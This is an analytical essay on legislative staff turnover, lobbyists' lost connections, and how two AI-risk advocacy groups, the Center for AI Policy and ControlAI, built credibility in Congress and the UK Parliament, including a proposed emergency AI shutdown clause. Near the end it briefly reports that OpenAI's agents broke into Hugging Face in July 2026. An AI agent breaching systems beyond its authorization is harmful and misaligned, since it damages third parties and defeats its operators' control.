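For 2025, LegiStorm (2026) gives an average turnover index of 0.72 for House offices and 0.29 for Senate offices. Taken literally, the House figure would mean that staff earning nearly three quarters of the average office's payroll left within a year. It is probably too high, because LegiStorm calculated it in mid-January 2026, before the House had published its fourth-quarter pay records, and the company warns that missing pay inflates the index. If the calculation included only nine months of pay, adding the other three would lower the figure to about 0.54, although any departures in the final quarter would raise it again.

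A few offices with very high turnover also raise the average. LegiStorm reports that Representative Victoria Spartz's index was five times the House average, or about 3.6. The index can go that high because an office can lose several people from the same post in a year. In 2025, the year after a presidential election, Republican House offices had nearly 75% more turnover than Democratic ones, and LegiStorm attributes much of this to moves into the new administration. Turnover was already high before 2025. Axios (2022) reported that House turnover in 2021 was the highest in decades, and LegiStorm ranked 2022 as the second-worst year for turnover since at least 2001.

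Turnover rates are much lower when they count people rather than salaries. LegBranch's *Which Senate offices had the highest staff turnover in 2017?* put average turnover that year at 18.75% in House members' offices and 16.67% in senators' offices. Turnover was slightly higher on committees, despite their reputation for long careers. LegBranch's *How do congressional committee staff turnover rates compare to personal staff turnover?* put the median committee's turnover at about 21% in each chamber, even though neither chamber had just changed hands. These percentages and LegiStorm's index measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how much turnover has grown since 2017.

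It is useful for an advocate to know how many of an office's current staff will still be there in two years. ProPublica calculated this for House members who served in both 2009 and 2011. On average they kept 64.2% of their staff, equivalent to losing about 20% a year. Retention ranged from 19% in Betty Sutton's office to 94% in Michael Capuano's, so an advocate's choice of offices may matter as much as the average rate.

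People who study Congress disagree about why aides leave. Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that campaigns for government transparency, said in Roll Call's *Can knowledge be power?* (2026) that there are "huge financial incentives" to leave for the private sector. For *Polarization and the Ties That Bind* (2024), Brant surveyed congressional staff in 2018 and checked a year later who had left. Salary did not significantly predict departure, but aides were more likely to leave if political polarization affected their job satisfaction. Brant suggests that people who take these jobs already know the pay is poor. Aides who had gained more knowledge and expertise on Capitol Hill were less likely to leave, which helps advocates who have spent time teaching them.

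Many members and aides who leave Congress become lobbyists. LegiStorm counted 866 who made the move in 2025, up 60% on 2024 and above the previous record of 777, set in 2007. Only 125 people moved from lobbying to Congress. LegiStorm said an earlier version of this count covered former congressional employees registering as lobbyists, so some of the 866 may have left Congress before 2025. A former aide can no longer act on an advocate's claim, but can vouch for the advocate to old colleagues or go to work for a company that opposes the advocate.

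Interns are the least durable contacts. Awan found that since 2009 only 13% of House interns have stayed in the House or returned to it.

### How many contacts a group can keep

Suppose 30% of a group's contacts in Congress leave each year. The group will have 49% of them left after one two-year Congress and about 24% after two. If only 15% left each year, it would still have about 52% after two Congresses.

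| Contacts lost each year | Left after one Congress | Left after two Congresses | Most a group can hold if it adds 60 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 41% | 300 |
| 30% | 49% | 24% | 200 |

The last column follows from a simple balance. A group that adds 60 contacts a year and loses 30% has 60 after the first year. It keeps 42 of those and adds 60 more, which makes 102 after the second year, then 131 and 152. Growth stops at 200, because 30% of 200 is 60 and all the new contacts now go to replace old ones. The general rule is:

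maximum number of contacts = contacts added each year ÷ share lost each year

At that maximum, the group met 102 of its 200 contacts in the last two years. If aides rarely find out whether the claims they hear are true, a group can't prove its accuracy in two years. So even a group that has worked in Washington for decades would have an unproven record with about half the aides it knows.

Both rates are illustrative. ProPublica's average matches the 20% row, but it covers all staff in offices whose members stayed, and the data are more than a decade old. A group's own contacts could leave faster if most are junior legislative aides, or more slowly if it has concentrated on experienced committee counsel. The group could check by comparing last year's contact list with a current staff directory. The example spreads departures evenly, although in practice they cluster around elections. It may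 also exaggerate the loss of long-standing contacts, since Brant's findings suggest that aides who have learned the job are more likely to stay.

### What lobbyists lose when a senator leaves

A contact list shows how many relationships end but not what they were worth. In *Revolving door lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) used lobbying revenue to estimate the value of one kind of relationship. They studied how each former congressional aide's revenue as a lobbyist changed when the politician they had worked for left office.

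A simple comparison between well-connected lobbyists and others would not have answered this, because former aides may also be abler or know more about lawmaking. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues therefore compared each lobbyist with himself or herself over time, using disclosures for every half-year from 1998 to 2008. In simplified form, their model is:

log of revenue = the lobbyist's usual level + β × number of former employers still in Congress + experience + changes common to lobbyists linked to the same party and chamber

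The coefficient β measures how much revenue a lobbyist gains from having a former employer still in office. A lobbyist knows as much about tax law or Senate procedure the day after their former employer leaves the Senate as the day before. If the lobbyist's revenue falls when the senator leaves, while lobbyists whose former employers stayed see no such fall, the lost connection is the likely reason.

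The revenue of lobbyists who had worked for a senator fell by 24% when that senator left office. For the median former aide, this was a loss of about $182,000 a year. Revenue here means the total value of the contracts a lobbyist worked on, not personal income. It showed no clear trend before the departure, dropped in the next half-year, and was still down by about 20% three years later. Eighty-eight lobbyists lost a connection to a senator this way, and some of them stopped lobbying. About half of the departures from the House and Senate were voluntary retirements.

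The size of the loss depended heavily on the politician's committees. Lobbyists lost 36% of their revenue when the departing senator had served on the Finance Committee and 31% when the senator had served on Appropriations. The departure of a House member had no statistically detectable effect on average, but lobbyists lost 35% if the member had served on Ways and Means, the House committee that writes tax law. There was no significant loss when the politician had sat on none of the most powerful money committees. Clients seem to have been paying for connections to powerful politicians, rather than to politicians in general.

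Blanes i Vidal and colleagues call aides' political connections "a perishable asset". They think their results fit best with theories in which connections help trade favours or pass on information, and less well with Hall and Deardorff's idea that lobbying is expert help for allies. But the findings don't rule that idea out, because an office may accept free help most readily from someone who used to work there.

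The study's results also separate the value of connections from the value of knowledge less cleanly than its design suggests. Some knowledge loses its value on the day the senator leaves. A former aide knows which arguments annoy the senator and what compromise the senator will accept, and clients may have paid for that as much as for a returned phone call. The typical lobbyist kept about three quarters of the revenue after the senator left. Expertise could explain some of this, but so could friendships with other members and aides, which the study did not measure.

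Revenue is only an indirect measure of credibility, since clients also pay for access. Still, the study gives an AI risk group a good reason not to depend on one well-placed senator. Credibility with a senator who has power over the group's bill is worth the most, so the group would lose the most if that senator left.

### What the new majority changes for AI policy

The Democrats' victory in November 2026 will change committee staffs as well as chairs. The majority party has more committee staff posts than the minority, so in January Democratic counsel will hire colleagues and some Republican committee aides will lose their jobs.

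NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress, ushering in a new era* (2026) lists seven Senate seats that Democrats took from Republicans, in North Carolina, South Carolina, Ohio, Texas, Kansas, Iowa and Maine. The next morning, Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026) reported that Democrats had 54 seats, with Alaska and Mississippi undecided. Even if they won both, they would be four short of the 60 votes most bills need. Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto", but said he and the Democrats would probably make deals at some point.

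The change of majority therefore affects hearings more than laws. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, expects that Democrats could hold hearings, investigate technology companies and press them for more accountability even if Trump blocks their bills. Committee chairs also choose witnesses, so an advocate whom the new majority's aides trust may soon testify. Testifying would give the advocate more access, but it would not by itself limit AI developers.

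Several Democrats want very strict limits. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, agreed. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had already introduced a bill to bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Ted Lieu plans to push to require developers to be able to shut down their systems. Mark Warner, who may become chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, prefers a process for testing and verifying models, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

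Many of the new members also arrive with positions on AI, whatever part super PAC money played in their races. Crowell & Moring and MeriTalk describe these:

| Newly elected member | What they want |
|---|---|
| Senator Abdul El-Sayed, Democrat, Michigan | A ban on superintelligence and on AI systems that design more capable ones, and an independent agency with powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration |
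| Senator James Talarico, Democrat, Texas | Tighter export controls on advanced chips, and training for workers whom AI may displace |
| Representative Scott Wiener, Democrat, California | Federal rules on catastrophic risk, independently verified safety standards, fines and whistleblower protections |
| Representative Manny Rutinel, Democrat, Colorado | Incident reports, independent reviews before major releases and whistleblower protections |
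| Representative William Lawrence, Democrat, Michigan | A pause on AI development, after a campaign against local data centers |
| Representative Jace Yarbrough, Republican, Texas | American leadership in AI and victory over China |

Wiener's move from Sacramento to Congress shows how credibility can carry over from one legislature to another. The Center for AI Safety and the Secure AI Project backed his AI safety bills in California, so he will already know their work when he arrives. But he will be one of 435 House members and won't chair a committee, and his colleagues have no such history with those groups.

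Other contacts are leaving. Brookings (2026) counted 56 House members who were stepping down, the most in over three decades, and found that the retiring Republicans had served only five terms on average. Susan Collins of Maine, one of the four Republican senators who had publicly opposed the moratorium on state AI laws by the last evening, lost her seat (AP, *Democrats win the US House and Senate*). Marjorie Taylor Greene, who admitted overlooking the moratorium in the House bill, resigned in January 2026. OPB's *More than 10% of Congress won’t return to their seats after 2026* (2025) lists Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, among the older Democrats who chose to retire. Advocates who had got to know Collins's or Greene's aides will have to find other Republican contacts, because Democrats alone cannot overcome a filibuster or a veto.

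Pending bills lapse in January too. They include the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June. It would require independent audits and incident reports, and would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill has 11 cosponsors from both parties. A new version could start with much of that support, but a Democratic chair will decide whether it gets a hearing.

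Voters may have given new members a reason to listen. Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the poll combined the two subjects, so it doesn't show how many voters were worried about catastrophic risk rather than their electricity bills.

### A British network after a landslide

An advocacy group whose supporters all belong to one party can lose many of them when that party loses an election, as the UK's 2024 general election showed. The Conservative Environment Network, founded by party insiders, asks Conservative MPs to support broad environmental principles. In a comparison of British campaigns, lgonza (2026) and a coauthor report that it once had more than 130 MPs, around 37% of the parliamentary party, and 49 after the election. They also give a figure of 80 current supporters without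 explaining the difference, which may come from a different date or from counting members of the House of Lords.

They conclude that organizing within one party is fragile. That is fair, but the network doesn't seem to have caused its loss of MPs. The Conservatives lost their place in government and most of their seats, winning only 121. The network's 49 remaining MPs were about 40% of the party, slightly more than before, so it kept its standing among Conservatives.

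Support from several parties would have helped the network mainly by giving it allies in the new government. It would have done less to limit the number of supporters lost. About half of the MPs elected in 2024 were new to the House of Commons, so a group with supporters spread evenly across the chamber would also have lost about half of them, compared with the network's 62%.

ControlAI's campaign began in December 2024, after the last general election, so its list of supporters has not yet been through one. Lgonza's comparison, written by members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI, counts 125 signatories as of May 5, 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Scotland and Wales elected new parliaments two days later, so some of the 32 may no longer hold seats. Elections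 cannot remove the peers, most of whom sit for life, but the Commons can usually overrule the Lords on legislation.

### Who gains when contacts disappear

Advocates lose less if they keep in touch with aides who change jobs. LegBranch found that 44% of the aides who left House members' offices in 2017 took another job in Congress, as did 63% of those who left committees and 69% of those who left senators' offices. Given that year's turnover rates, only about 10% of aides in House members' offices, 7 or 8% of committee aides and 5% of aides in senators' offices left Congress altogether. An aide who trusted an advocate in one office may recommend the same advocate in the next. But the new job may have nothing to do with AI, and after a change of majority fewer of the losing party's aides will find another job in Congress.

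Some committees also keep their staff much longer than others. In 2017 Senate Appropriations lost 7% of its staff and House Rules lost 8%, and the intelligence and foreign policy committees were among the five most stable in each chamber. An advocate who works on chip exports or foreign cyberattacks might reasonably expect to deal with the same counsel for years. The Senate Judiciary Committee, whose subcommittee later heard testimony from Dario Amodei and William Saunders, lost more than a third of its staff that year, so an advocate would have had less reason to expect contacts there to last.

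Turnover also limits how far ahead older organizations can get. Suppose a group that has worked in Washington for ten years and a new group both add 60 contacts a year. If nobody left, after two more years the older group would have 720 contacts and the newcomer 120, or one sixth as many. If 30% leave each year, the older group has 197 and the newcomer 102, more than half as many. These counts somewhat overstate the newcomer's position, because it lacks the older group's long relationships with the aides who stayed, who are probably more senior.

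A company can also lose the access it has bought, since lobbyists lose connections when senators leave office, but it can replace those connections quickly. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues cite research showing that former aides get more lobbying business when their party controls the House or Senate, which suggests that clients move to lobbyists who know the winners. A technology company can hire a lobbyist who used to work for an incoming chair, while a small AI risk group may have to wait for the chair to answer its emails.

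Turnover erases bad reputations as well as good ones. An aide who caught an advocate in a serious error may tell a few colleagues, but a successor who never hears about it will start with an open mind. This helps a habitual exaggerator as much as an honest newcomer who made one early mistake. Sobel's model also implies that an informant has less to lose by lying if the listener is likely to leave within a year or two. High turnover may therefore make information less accurate, as well as making it harder to remember who was right.

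LegiStorm suggests that high turnover can leave an office more dependent on lobbyists for advice, and Beckel told Roll Call much the same about offices that lack institutional knowledge. Neither measured the effect, but it is plausible, and it would give both AI risk groups and their opponents an opening. In January 2027, aides in dozens of new offices will be looking for people to explain the AI bills their bosses promised to support. AI companies' lobbyists, who far outnumber those of the risk groups, will also be calling them.

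## What two new organizations achieved without contacts

A new group can get meetings at congressional offices without an election. Akash Wasil held his 50 to 70 meetings with staff in May and June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release. He found that staff were very curious about AI and had few settled opinions about it. He thought his main achievement was getting them to think more about AI risk and add it to their offices' lists of priorities. Many asked whether he had draft legislation, and he concluded that offices expect anyone with ideas for regulation to have written them up as a short bill. One reader who had tried similar work in Washington warned him that staff have perhaps a hundred other priorities, many with advocates of their own.

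Two organizations have since tried to build something more lasting from meetings like these. The Center for AI Policy focused on Congress from June 2023 until it closed in 2025. ControlAI has focused mainly on the UK Parliament since late 2024. Both started without insiders and have published enough about themselves to show how far a newcomer can get in two years.

### The Center for AI Policy's two years in Congress

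The Center for AI Policy began with four volunteers with no political experience. They wanted a federal authority that could license advanced AI systems, track the hardware those systems run on and halt development in an emergency. They decided to tell policymakers openly that their reason was the risk of extinction.

Green-Lowe, who joined as legislative director and later ran the center, says it held 406 congressional meetings in just under two years, with an average of about six full-time staff. It averaged roughly 18 meetings a month, fewer than Wasil did, but its staff were also writing a model bill, research papers and a weekly newsletter. They held panels on subjects aides already cared about, such as AI and music or AI and education, mainly to meet aides who had never heard of the center.

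Green-Lowe says the center met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. But 406 meetings over that period average about 53 a quarter. Even if the pace doubled once the team had grown, the center can't have been seeing much more than a hundred people regularly, in a Congress with 535 voting members. It may have chosen the right people, since many offices do little on AI.

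The three edits that offices accepted all concerned how government would supervise AI. They gave a safety office more power, protected the financial independence of safety officials, and assigned new powers to an agency that could use them well. Green-Lowe says the offices were fairly senior but does not name them, because that would breach Washington norms. None of the bills passed, which he blames on an unusually unproductive Congress. An aide could judge such edits by reading them, so their acceptance shows that the offices found them useful more than that they trusted the people who proposed them.

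The center also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop ways for companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers. Green-Lowe was dismayed that nobody else had endorsed it. The sponsor evidently welcomed the support, but with no other endorsers to choose from, this doesn't show that the sponsor preferred the center to other groups.

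Requests for advice are better evidence of credibility. According to Green-Lowe, several offices invited the center, unprompted, to propose AI safety measures for the annual defense and spending bills, and it submitted 15. He says legislative directors and committee counsel also routinely asked for its opinion. If he is right, a group less than two years old had won some trust from people who write laws. But he was appealing for donations with about a month's money left, so he had a strong reason to describe these contacts favorably. An office may also invite many groups to submit ideas for a bill that passes every year.

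The center also had contacts by then. It made its first professional hires in the winter of 2023, about half a year after its launch. By 2025 its lobbying team included a former legislative director to a Republican congressman and a former technology adviser to a Democratic congresswoman. Offices may have trusted these people before they trusted the center. Only the first few months are a good test of what outsiders can do alone, and Green-Lowe's account does not link any particular result to that period.

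After the center closed, one of its former research fellows wrote that nobody really knows what impact it had. He said it was built for future impact and that its relationships would have opened up more opportunities over time. The center endorsed two congressional candidates who had pledged to make AI safety a priority. One of them, the New Jersey Republican Tom Kean Jr., later wrote to the heads of AI companies with questions about their voluntary security commitments. His letter echoed phrases from the center's candidate survey. This is the closest thing to visible evidence of the center's impact, but Kean may have taken the wording from the survey and the idea from somewhere else.

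### Why its funders left, and what became of its contacts

Green-Lowe says that in 2024, raising a year's salary for a new employee at the center took about an hour of work, while finding the employee took about 80 hours. Several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. The center reached its full size of ten in January 2025. By May it had about $150,000 left and was spending $133,000 a month. Eight funders had declined to help. Green-Lowe says none of them offered a specific criticism, though some had heard from others that the center was not worth funding.

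The former research fellow criticized the center more harshly. He wrote that it had hired too quickly, which left some people in jobs that did not suit them and the group without enough technical expertise. Staff disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two members of the founding team left early. People familiar with the funders told him that these failings mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy, and he came to give them more weight.

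Funders also had two worries that applied to any such group. A staffer who has met one AI safety group may not make time for the next, and advocacy can backfire by turning AI safety into a partisan issue or by helping to pass a badly designed law that Congress never repeals. The former fellow agreed that advocacy can backfire but doubted that meeting one group makes people less willing to meet others. He pointed to Representative Bill Foster, who toured the center's demonstrations of AI risks in February 2025 and later attended other groups' events. Foster is a physicist, though, and might have gone to those events anyway.

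If AI risk groups share a reputation, a funder can reasonably refuse money to a weak one. But if credibility with Congress takes years to build, it's wasteful to judge a group after less than two years and then let its relationships lapse. A funder who believed both would support only a few groups and stick with them. The former fellow thought grantmakers instead favoured projects with immediate, concrete results, which puts lobbying at a disadvantage even when it is working.

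Green-Lowe had warned that closure would damage the center's relationships with Congress and make it harder for later advocates to get a hearing. Nobody appears to have asked congressional offices whether it did. The center left its model bill and a package of internal documents for any successor, but its lobbyists took their personal contacts with them. An aide who liked one of the lobbyists may still take calls from that person at a new employer, perhaps about a different subject. The center's own credibility probably had little value once it had no staff. If 30% of contacts leave each year, the rate used as an illustration earlier, about half of the center's contacts will have left their posts by mid-2027.

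The closure is therefore weak evidence about Congress. Donors withdrew from the center, and as far as anyone has reported, the offices did not.

### How ControlAI found 125 supporters

ControlAI's staff briefed British lawmakers on the extinction risk from superintelligence and made a simpler request, asking them to support a short statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. About three people worked on this full time, by lgonza's count.

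They also met decision-makers directly. García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, and all but 14 included a parliamentarian. An MP or peer who likes an argument can sign the same day, whereas the aides the Center for AI Policy mainly dealt with have to persuade a boss before anything can happen.

García Martínez describes growth in three stages. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to find, because nobody else had signed and each felt exposed. The next 30 or 40 joined steadily, in proportion to the number of briefings. Once there were 40 to 50 supporters, they began introducing ControlAI to their colleagues, meetings became easier to get, and some lawmakers joined without her team contacting them.

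The published figures fit this account. By May 2025, García Martínez had met about 70 lawmakers, and about one in three of them had signed. In March 2026, Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, put the rate at about one in two. lgonza reports 125 signatories and more than 160 meetings as of May 5, 2026. The rate lgonza gives, 48.5%, excludes anyone who signed without a meeting or before their meeting began.

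If 48.5% of 160 briefings produced a signature, about 78 signatories came from briefings. The first 70 briefings produced about 23 of them, so the next 90 produced about 55, a success rate of roughly 60%. The other 47 signatories, more than a third of the total, signed without a briefing. Lgonza credits only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents, so most of the 47 must have come through colleagues, publicity or ControlAI's own messages. This rough calculation treats each meeting as one lawmaker, which can't be quite right, but a modest error would not change the pattern.

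The reason recruitment became easier is less clear. Lawmakers who arrive through a colleague's introduction are probably more sympathetic than those who answer a cold email, so the success rate could rise even if nobody trusted ControlAI more than before. García Martínez also credits outside events, such as the spread of sexualized deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. The list of names had also gained credibility of its own, since an MP who signs because 50 colleagues already have is relying on those colleagues. ControlAI therefore did not have to prove itself to each new signatory.

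### Two debates and an emergency power

Peers raised the threat from superintelligence in two House of Lords debates in January 2026, one of them about an international moratorium. They repeatedly questioned ministers about the government's plans, including whether it would consider a ban. Andrea says ControlAI's work led to the debates. That is plausible, because about 46 peers had signed its statement by May, but some of them might have raised the subject without ControlAI. The debates put the issue on the record but did not commit the government to any action.

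An amendment that reached the Commons in March came closer to lawmaking. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, drafted it with ControlAI's input as an addition to a government cybersecurity bill. Eleven other MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, backed it. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the full text of the amendment, new clause 12 (NC12). It would have allowed regulations letting a minister order the shutdown of data centers, or of AI systems running in them, during an emergency. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within a week. Data center operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises. The government would have had to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligent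 AI.

Alex Sobel called the clause a kill switch. Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) records him telling MPs on June 2 that it would cover the development of superintelligent AI in UK data centers, and that the government could act on sufficient evidence that things were about to go wrong. The wording was narrower than that, because the minister first needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had already helped to compromise a network. Read literally, the clause gave a minister no way to stop a company that was training a dangerous model but had not yet lost control of it, a gap that a lawyer in the department would have spotted quickly. Lgonza's summary of the clause also leaves out the condition about a compromised network.

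MPs debated NC12 on June 16 along with many other proposed changes, but never voted on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three amendments that went to a vote, which concerned digital sovereignty, a register of hostile states and the sharing of information with countries that do not guarantee fair trials. MPs rejected all three. The bill then passed its final Commons stage, evidently without NC12.

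Still, the clause is better evidence of trust than the signatures. About a year and a half after ControlAI's first briefing, at least one MP accepted its help with legislative text and sponsored the resulting clause. His co-sponsors risked less, since backbench amendments seldom pass and the government would have rewritten any clause it accepted.

### ControlAI against eight other campaigns

Lgonza and a coauthor compared ControlAI's recruitment with that of eight other British campaigns and ranked its speed at or near the top. They concluded that more money for ControlAI's outreach would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence. They disclose that both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also supplied data and could comment on a draft. The two writers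 published their work openly to invite criticism.

The counts of supporters are probably reliable, because campaigns like to publicize their supporters' names. The authors' judgments are more open to doubt, such as their rating of signing ControlAI's statement as a "high" commitment and joining the Conservative Environment Network as a "low" one. They also counted MPs, peers and members of the devolved legislatures together. Nearly two thirds of ControlAI's signatories are not MPs, and peers do not answer to voters. The table uses the authors' figures to compare how fast each campaign gained support from MPs.

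| Campaign | Supporters | Time | MPs gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, on superintelligence | 125 parliamentarians, about 46 of them MPs | 16 months | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5.5 years | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 7.3 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 |
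| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against climate targets | About 50, mostly MPs | About 3 years | 1.4 |
| Conservative Environment Network | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | Under 1 |
| Results UK, on global poverty | More than 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | Under 1 |

By this measure, ControlAI recruited MPs about as fast as Zero Hour and much more slowly than the People's Pledge or the Big Ask. Its pace would be even slower if lgonza had counted from García Martínez's first briefings in September 2024 instead of from December. In the other two campaigns compared, the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months and Greenpeace collected pledges from 223,737 voters, but neither recruited parliamentarians.

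The reported figure for ControlAI's reach, about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, also looks too high. It implies a total of about 1,400 parliamentarians, roughly the Commons and Lords combined. The figure seems to include the 32 devolved signatories but leave the legislatures they sit in out of the total. With those legislatures included, the share is a little over 7%.

Comparing monthly averages is unfair to long campaigns, which tend to sign up their easiest supporters early. It is also unfair to ControlAI, because the faster campaigns had large advantages. Boris Johnson joined the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch, and a poll had already found that 61% of the public wanted a referendum. The Big Ask had well over a hundred staff and about 200,000 people who wrote to their MPs, and it asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion. ControlAI had three people and a subject that most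 MPs had hardly considered. Its claim to be the fastest is wrong, but it was unusually quick for such a small group with an unfamiliar cause.

The Big Ask achieved more than ControlAI in about the same time. The government announced a climate change bill 18 months after the Big Ask began, and Parliament passed it two years later. At about the same age, ControlAI had an amendment that had not been put to a vote.

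Part of the reason may be that ControlAI has hardly met any of the ministers who control most legislation. Lgonza and the coauthor searched official records from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025 and found at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, the industry had 314 meetings and ControlAI had none. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while all the non-industry groups combined had 28. The comparison is not like for like, as Lgonza and the coauthor acknowledge, because ControlAI chose to concentrate on backbenchers. ControlAI has also briefed the Prime Minister's office, and ministers meet companies for many legitimate reasons.

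### The same method in Washington and Ottawa

ControlAI began working on Congress in mid-2025. Lgonza reports that, with little more than one full-time employee, it briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months. ControlAI now says it has given more than 100 briefings and helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. It asks for a global ban on developing superintelligence. It doesn't support the data center moratoriums that some possible allies in Congress want, because it thinks moratoriums would not address the risk of extinction.

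Both figures measure effort. ControlAI opens its account of its British work with the number of lawmakers who agreed, but gives no such number for the United States. Message totals also make it easy to overestimate how many people took part. Andrea's earlier total of more than 160,000 messages, for Britain and the United States together, came from just over 30,000 people, an average of about five each.

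ControlAI's results in Canada are more encouraging. Its one employee there met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and Andrea says this led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Andrea testified, as did other AI risk advocates, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For a committee, inviting a newcomer to testify is a bigger step than signing a statement is for a member, though committees also invite witnesses to hear views they don't share.

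In early 2025, Green-Lowe reported that proposing a pause or ban on superintelligence tended to bring blank stares and a quick end to the meeting, while proposing mandatory security audits brought invitations to return and meet more senior staff. By November 2026, several Democrats in Congress were openly calling for a ban. A year of alarming incidents had contributed to this change, and ControlAI may have helped a little. A newcomer who asked for a ban in 2026 didn't need more credibility than Green-Lowe had, because some offices already wanted a ban.

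### How far this refutes the claim that credibility is slow

In these cases, everyone who tried got meetings within weeks or months, with or without experienced staff. An unknown group therefore doesn't have to spend years in a capital before legislators will listen. In Britain, a small team also got politicians across the political spectrum to sign a statement about extinction.

These results are much weaker evidence about whether legislators would rely on such a group. A signature on ControlAI's statement doesn't show that an office would trust ControlAI on the text of a bill. Alex Sobel's amendment suggests that one office might. The Center for AI Policy's invitations to propose text for the defense and spending bills suggest that a few congressional offices would too, if Green-Lowe described the invitations accurately. So a newcomer can probably win that kind of trust from individual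 offices within two years, but neither group has shown that it had such trust across a legislature.

The differences between the two legislatures make it hard to say which group did better. A British backbencher who signs a statement on AI will rarely have to vote on a bill that puts it into effect. A member of Congress who signs one can expect the advocate to return with a bill to cosponsor and an AI company to object. The same signature would therefore be worth more in Washington and harder to get. MPs also have few staff to keep visitors away, which suits a campaign that relies on talking to politicians in person.

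The two groups also faced different demand. During most of the Center for AI Policy's existence, Congress passed very few laws, and offices had little reason to find out whether a new source was reliable on the details. ControlAI arrived in Westminster soon after an election in which Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models. ControlAI's statement asked the government to keep that promise, which made it easy for Labour MPs to support and gave opposition MPs a reason to criticize ministers. Growing public concern then helped ControlAI further. A group with the same staff and message might have found far fewer supporters in 2022.

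Both histories also come largely from people who worked for the groups or wanted them to get more money. Groups that wrote to every office without success are less likely to have published an account, so these two well-documented cases probably make a newcomer's chances look better than they are.

The Center for AI Policy never expected Congress to pass its bill in an ordinary year. Green-Lowe hoped that when a disaster or near miss made legislators want to act, a plan would be ready and aides would know whom to call. The center closed about a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

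## Credibility borrowed from scientists, company insiders and sudden events

An aide who has never met an advocate may still believe a warning about AI if a Nobel laureate has already given it. Borrowed credibility rests on a messenger's fame, office or inside knowledge rather than on past dealings with the legislature. The messenger can attend the meeting or just be named in a document. A sudden event can also make a warning more believable. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an advocate who warned about rogue agents could point to the news.

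Borrowed credibility can work at a first meeting because an aide can confirm in a minute that a famous scientist signed a warning, whereas learning whether the visitor is reliable takes years. The aide can also defend the claim to a sceptical boss without vouching for an unknown nonprofit. A warning against the speaker's own interest is better evidence of sincerity than most of what lobbyists say, because a company researcher who gives up a salary to criticize the company has little obvious reason to lie.

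### Showing the list of names

García Martínez of ControlAI says that if she simply tells a British lawmaker that AI poses an extinction risk, the lawmaker asks how, and she has to make the whole case herself. If she instead says that scientists and company heads called reducing this risk a global priority in a 2023 public statement, she can hand over the list of signatories. She explains that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are two of the scientists behind modern AI, and points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some lawmakers notice Bill Gates further down. They then wonder why all these people are worried, which is an easier question for her to answer. Hinton won his Nobel Prize the year after he signed, which has made the list more impressive.

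Some parliamentarians reply that technology executives exaggerate AI's power to attract investors. García Martínez considers this a fair concern, but answers that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks and that some company employees were willing to forfeit millions of dollars in equity to do the same. This is a good reply to the charge of hype, though it doesn't show that their beliefs are correct. She also quotes Peter Kyle, who said in 2025, as UK technology secretary, that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. A Labour backbencher may care more about his statement than about any scientist's opinion.

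García Martínez did not test the two openings on similar groups of lawmakers. About one in three lawmakers signed ControlAI's statement in her first 70 or so briefings, but some might have signed without seeing the list.

### What Congress was already doing before Coxon resigned

In September 2026, members of Congress responded to a warning from a company insider. Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and wrote on X that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The thread drew nearly 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). Coxon had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He spent most of that time at OpenAI, which he had left only in July.

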